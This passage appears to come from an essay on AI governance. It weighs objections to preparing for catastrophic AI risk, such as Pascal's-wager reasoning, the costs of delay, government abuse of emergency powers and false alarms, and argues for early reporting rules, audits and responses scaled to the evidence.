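Etzioni objects that planning for unlikely disasters because they would be terrible can justify almost anything. He compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to act as if God exists. The objection works against tiny probabilities but not against a 10% or 20% chance, since people insure their houses against fires far less likely than that.

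Delay can also do harm. If advanced AI would bring medical cures forward by years, slowing it down means that some people die who would have lived. Pachocki sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is less circular if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. These are strong arguments against a long pause based on weak evidence, but they hardly count against reporting rules, outside audits or emergency plans, which need not slow research much and would make it easier to keep a later pause short.

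A government could also abuse the power to stop AI research, or misuse what it learned from monitoring every lab. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favors. They recommend legal limits on how governments use AI, and ways for citizens to detect and contest abuses, but say such safeguards can take years to establish. The risk of abuse is therefore a reason to write the rules early and carefully, because a government that improvises emergency powers during an intelligence explosion is unlikely to limit them well.

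False alarms are a harder problem. People ignore fire alarms largely because most of them are false, and a government that restricted AI research in 2027 for a danger that never appeared would find it harder to do so again. The best protection is to match the response to the evidence. Weak signs of danger can justify measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as confidential reporting. Limits on training can wait for stronger signs, if the law and the means of checking compliance are already in place.
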